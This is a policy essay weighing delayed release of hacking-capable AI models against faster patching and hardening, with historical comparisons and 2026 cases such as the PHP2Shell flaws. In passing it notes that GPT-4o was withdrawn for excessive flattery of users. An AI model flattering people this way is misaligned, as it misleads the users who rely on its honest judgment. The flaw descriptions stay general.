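| Exports of strong encryption | US government | Foreign products spread and the government relaxed its rules | Almost 23 years after RSA became public, to 2000 | Continued interception of foreign messages |
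| Accurate civilian GPS | US military | Ground stations corrected the errors, then Clinton ended the policy | About 10 years, 1990–2000 | Developing regional blocking |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, later most states by treaty | Rivals used spies, their own research and foreign technology | 4 years against the Soviet Union, decades against most countries | Building an inspection system |

The table cannot include secrets that no outsider has rediscovered, so restrictions may last longer than it suggests. But the 23-year figure for encryption exports overstates the delay, because foreigners could use the published methods throughout.

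### Would limits on AI last as long?

Restrictions last longest when a technology depends on a scarce physical input. Governments can guard enriched uranium, but they could not withdraw the RSA encryption method once people had read about it. Training a leading AI model also requires a scarce input, a large supply of advanced chips. Once trained, however, the model's weights can be copied with almost no further resources, whereas every additional bomb needs more uranium.

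A closed model is more like GPS. The US military controlled the satellites and could give civilians a worse signal than it gave its own forces, much as Anthropic gives the public Fable and vetted users Mythos. But a rival to GPS required new satellites, which took years and cost billions, while open-weight models have matched closed ones in hacking within months. Withholding a function is therefore unlikely to keep working for ten years.

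A secret can also last longer when few groups are able to discover it. Wallerstein described cryptography in 1982 as a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The field's small size probably helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret for so long, though it did not preserve GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption. Few companies can train the best AI models, but they often make similar discoveries, and AI can do some of the research. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding mathematical attacks, anyone with enough computing power can start using it to search for them that day. Officials can also misjudge how far behind a rival is. Ellis's judgment about Diffie and Hellman proved wrong within a month.

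Restrictions on encryption were easiest to keep while few people wanted to buy it. AI models already have hundreds of millions of users, and businesses would resist any broad limit. Demand is lower for a model that writes exploits, so limiting only that function would meet less resistance, though security companies would still pay for such a model to help them repair software. Nuclear technology also has a legitimate use, producing electricity, but inspectors can check a reactor's fuel much more easily than a developer can check why someone wants an exploit.

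Lasting controls also need agreement among the countries that could supply the technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls, but by the late 1990s Finnish and Russian encryption was competing with American products. The United States and China have no agreement to keep particular AI capabilities scarce.

Even if the two governments wanted a treaty, checking compliance would be harder than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could find large data centres and count their chips, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a model to hack. Inspectors would have little chance of finding hidden copies of a finished model, because even the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on a portable hard drive.

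## What a delay is worth and what it costs

A restriction that fails within months can still be worthwhile if people use those months to prepare. IBM used its secret attack on encryption to strengthen DES, while GCHQ apparently did little with Cocks's method during the three years when no one else had it. Delaying the release of an AI model likewise means fewer attacks succeed later if software makers use the time to fix flaws. Otherwise, the public goes without the model and gets no benefit from the delay.

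### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into ordinary defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not a security specialist.

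Toner prefers this to trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce indefinitely. The best model costs more to train each year, but matching a given level of ability costs less. A government that wants to follow the leading developers can watch a few huge data centres. It would have to watch more and smaller computers every year to stop everyone from getting a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

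Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, and testers can lengthen it by recognising a danger sooner. An earlier warning doesn't delay public access, but it only helps the people who receive it. CAISI doesn't have to publish what it finds in American models, and the NSA's tests are classified. A software company that is not a trusted partner may therefore not learn what a model can do until its release.

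*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case for preparation as a complement to limits on the models themselves. Neither work claims there will be enough time. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly and greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people already have, and that several threats could arrive at once.

### How much a head start saves

Suppose a restricted model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The maker releases a fix immediately, and users install it at a pace that halves the number of exposed systems every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is (1/2)^(*t*/30). Attackers who get a similar model after 30 days would find 50% of the systems still exposed, compared with 12.5% after 90 days.

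Several assumptions in this example inflate the value of the delay. The table changes them one at a time and then all together. The two-week repair time is an average that Anthropic reported, and the other numbers are invented. The percentages are averages over all the flaws and systems.

| Assumption | Exposed after 30 days | Exposed after 90 days | Exposed however long the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
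| The original example | 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| The maker needs 14 days to write the fix | 69% | 17% | 0% |
| Owners never update a fifth of the systems | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Defenders miss 40% of the flaws that attackers will find | 70% | 48% | 40% |
| The makers of half the systems can't use the model | 75% | 56% | 50% |
| All four problems | 93% | 80% | 76% |

With all four problems, tripling the head start protects only another 13% of the systems. Giving more makers access, or getting owners to update neglected equipment, would do more than a longer wait.

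Each of these problems has real examples. Attackers were trying to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, about 64 days before cPanel's makers warned users in April 2026, according to Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). A head start could have helped defenders only if they had used it to find that flaw.

Old equipment can stay vulnerable even when developers fix a flaw quickly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it, but device makers still have to put the new version into their products, and some owners will never install the update.

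A head start for the government alone may not protect anyone. Under the executive order, officials can have a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. Unless officials pass on the flaws they find, software makers will have fixed none of them by the end of that period.

### How fast people really patch

Measured rates vary much more than a single 30-day figure suggests. In July 2026, researchers disclosed wp2shell, a set of flaws in WordPress, which many websites run on. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that 25% of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server open to the internet when the flaws became public, and 10% did a day later. At that pace, the share halves about every 18 hours. The share with any vulnerable copy, including ones that outsiders couldn't reach, fell only from 60% to 50% over the same day, a pace that would halve it about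 every four days.

WordPress forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). The makers of hospital scanners and factory controls can rarely force updates. Wiz's figures also cover only the first day, when the most attentive administrators patch, so patching probably slowed after that.

Attackers were still faster than defenders. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, reports that attacks began about 90 minutes after WordPress released the patch. If exposed organisations patched at a steady pace that day, about 94% of them were still vulnerable when the attacks began.

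Some industrial control systems are at the other extreme and receive minor updates every 178 days on average in RAND's study. A fix released with the next regular update would take about 89 days to appear, so a 90-day head start would be nearly over before operators could begin installing it.

A hold of one to three months therefore seems most useful for systems that people update over several weeks. Well-run websites need only days to update once a fix exists, and much factory equipment takes longer to update than any hold on a model is likely to last.

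### What defenders did with Mythos

Anthropic's partner programme is the best evidence of what defenders do with a head start. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the announcement, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

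Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. It gave more detail about a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
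| Reported to the projects | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that the projects had asked to receive without a human check. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic expected many more fixes, because it normally gives projects 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It also thought it had missed some fixes that projects had not announced. It acknowledged that it was adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

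Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet, and including them would raise it. Anthropic expected its search to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws even if the model found nothing more. If maintainers fixed 75 a week, they would need a year to fix them all.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to check its data. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but it could still let an independent group check its totals.

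Meanwhile, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. It attributed the faster pace largely to companies repairing their own code instead of sending reports to volunteers and waiting. This suggests that there were too few people to check and repair code, and that a stronger model made the queue longer. Keeping Mythos from the public gave maintainers time to work through the queue, but paying for more maintainers would have shortened it without restricting access to the model.

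### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had to urgently fix two critical flaws. The Hacker News credits researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI with finding them. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a web request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment, one of the flaws could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use this to run programs on the server without logging in.

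The researchers reported the flaws privately, which gave the PHP project a head start. But consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists slowed work on one flaw for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). A week before the fixes came out, Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asked for money from companies that rely on PHP.

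The flaws did not stay secret until the planned announcement on 22 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports from the time, records that somebody tried to exploit them on 17 October on one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of them. Details leaked more widely on 20 October, and the project moved its release forward to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. In the twelve hours before the release, several more attackers tried exploits on Amazon's decoys.

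*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys from 414 addresses (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Only two succeeded, both from the same address. Not every decoy was vulnerable, so these figures don't give the success rate on real servers.

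Researchers at the security company Dream found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, put the total at 24 firewalls, after attacks on targets in four countries. These breaches were serious, but far short of the disaster many people had expected. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

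Luck with the technical details seems to have helped. According to an explanation that Tsai quotes, an attacker has to reach the same part of the server several times in a row, and on a busy server other visitors' requests get in the way. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys that he had set up to make the attack easy. The security company Trail of Bits said it had built but not released an exploit that worked on ordinary busy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

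A skilled team could build a reliable attack, but most attackers apparently could not in the first week. AI developers withhold this skill from the public. The PHP case supports withholding it, but only weakly, because nobody has shown that the safeguards on public models stopped the attackers, who may have just found the problem hard. With the WordPress flaws in July, by contrast, Wiz saw working exploits against arbitrary targets soon after publication.

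More months of secrecy would probably have helped PHP's users very little. The project had not made good use of the months it had, and the risk of a leak grew with each additional week. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that the project had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the rushed October repair had missed. More specialists could have shortened the first wait and perhaps caught the missed flaw.

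### Who pays for the wait

Wordfence, which sells protection for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers against wp2shell immediately and its free users after 30 days. Delaying broad access to an AI model divides defenders in a similar way. Selected partners can search their code for flaws with the best model, while a small software company with the same kind of flaws has to wait. Attackers who find those flaws by other means can exploit them in the meantime.

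The strongest reply is that small organisations benefit when others have access. A rural hospital rarely examines the code of its scanners or record system, but it is safer if the manufacturers do. A hospital without technical staff might benefit more from a subsidised technician to install updates than from a subsidised model. But this reply fails if the manufacturer isn't a partner either. Subsidised access should therefore reach small suppliers of critical software as well as the hospitals and utilities that the executive order mentions.

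Independent researchers are harder to compensate for a delay, because nobody can know in advance which of them will find an important flaw. Developers can vet individual applicants, as Anthropic does for its generally available models through its Cyber Verification Program, but a student or hobbyist without an employer to vouch for them may still struggle to qualify.

Developers lose sales during a hold. If a rival needs four to seven months to match a new capability, a 30-day hold uses up a seventh to a quarter of the time when the developer can charge the most for it. Some of this income is only postponed, and partners can pay in the meantime. A large company can therefore afford a short hold of known length, but an unpredictable one makes it hard to sign contracts or plan purchases of computing power.

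Limits on who may work with a model could also cause a developer to lose staff, since many top researchers are foreign nationals. A researcher who can't use the company's best model has a reason to move to a competitor, perhaps one abroad. Checking people individually would avoid most of this loss, though it takes longer than excluding people by nationality.

Fewer people examine a restricted model, so its faults may stay hidden for longer. Ordinary users of OpenAI's GPT-4o update noticed the excessive flattery that led the company to withdraw it. A restricted model can still be tested independently, as Mythos Preview was when Britain's AI Security Institute examined it while the public had no access to it. But a government institute and a few chosen companies will miss problems that millions of users would run into, especially those unrelated to national security.

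### Power over the list

The officials and companies that control early access gain power over everyone else. They decide which banks and software makers can find flaws in their own systems first, and they know more than outsiders about what is coming. Stan reports that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its testing framework. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories.

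The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people can misuse AI but argues that extraordinary measures need a correspondingly strong justification, particularly when they weaken democratic accountability. It notes that even nuclear controls, which could rely on a scarce material, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation to enforce.

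Defenders of the American scheme can reply that somebody has to choose when early access is scarce, and that an elected government is more accountable than a company. This is a good argument for government involvement, but a government is accountable only if people can see how it chooses. The Federation of American Scientists proposes public criteria based on what an organisation does, so a water company that was refused access could point to the work that should qualify it.

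Under the Federation's plan, outsiders would check the NSA's tests, but agencies would still make the final decision. The checks could therefore catch a faulty test, but they would not stop officials from favouring one company over another. Preventing that would require giving rejected applicants written reasons and somewhere to appeal.

### When other measures do better

Faster patching works better than a hold whenever a fix exists. In the earlier example, the share of systems still exposed depends on the length of the head start divided by the time users take to halve the number exposed. If they halved it every 15 days instead of every 30, 25% of systems would be exposed after 30 days, the same as after a 60-day hold at the old pace. Faster patching also protects people from attackers who never needed the restricted model. A government can speed up patching by paying maintainers, requiring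 suppliers to deliver updates promptly and funding automatic updates. The main risk is that a hurried update breaks something, which is more serious for medical equipment such as a ventilator than for a blog.

Delaying broad access to a model is more useful when the weaknesses it could expose have no quick fix. Replacing weak encryption takes years, and improving ordinary patching would not reduce that to weeks.

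Hardening means setting up a system so that one flaw does limited damage. Owners can separate important machines from the internet, require a second login check and keep logs that reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends such steps because they don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time. They also help with old equipment and undiscovered flaws, where a delay does little. In the PHP attacks that Dream investigated, the intruders used a second exploit, in the operating system, to gain full control. Blocking that step could have limited the damage even if the server still had the PHP flaw.

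The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that security increasingly depends on hardening and monitoring the systems people use, much as banks deal with fraud, and less on whether adversaries can obtain computing power. This is convincing for common crime, but less so for a foreign intelligence service patient enough to find a way around every layer of defense. Delaying such a service's access to the best tools by a few months could still matter.

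Punishing misuse works best when the offender is within reach of the police and could have committed the crime with almost any model, such as someone who uses a cloned voice to cheat pensioners in his own city. Delaying broad access to a model does more than punishment against attackers in countries that won't arrest them.

Restrictions with fixed end dates keep some of the benefit of a hold and limit its drawbacks. The software industry has long used them. A researcher who finds a flaw conventionally publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so promptly. A hold on a model could work the same way. Partners would get the model first, and everyone else would get it on a date announced at the start. The executive order sets such a limit for the government's early look but none for the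 partners' exclusive period.

An end date makes sense because each month of delay usually protects fewer systems than the one before. In the original example, the first month protects 50% of the systems, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and the fourth about 6%. If a month without the model harms the public as much as leaving 10% of systems exposed, the hold should end after three months. That harm is hard to estimate, but it doesn't shrink each month as the benefit does. Open-weight models also catch up in four to seven months, and after that a hold would no longer protect anyone from attackers who can download a substitute.

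An open-ended hold works better than a fixed delay if release would cause severe harm and the developer doesn't yet have adequate safeguards. In May, Anthropic said it would release models like Mythos to the public once it had much stronger safeguards, but gave no date. Such a condition can be more sensible than a date, but the company that decides when it has been met also wants to sell the model.

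An agency could instead use a condition that outsiders can check, such as 90% of the affected servers having the fix, and add a final date in case that never happens. At the pace in the example, reaching 90% would take about 100 days. If exposed WordPress sites had kept up the pace that Wiz measured on the first day, they would have reached it in two and a half days.
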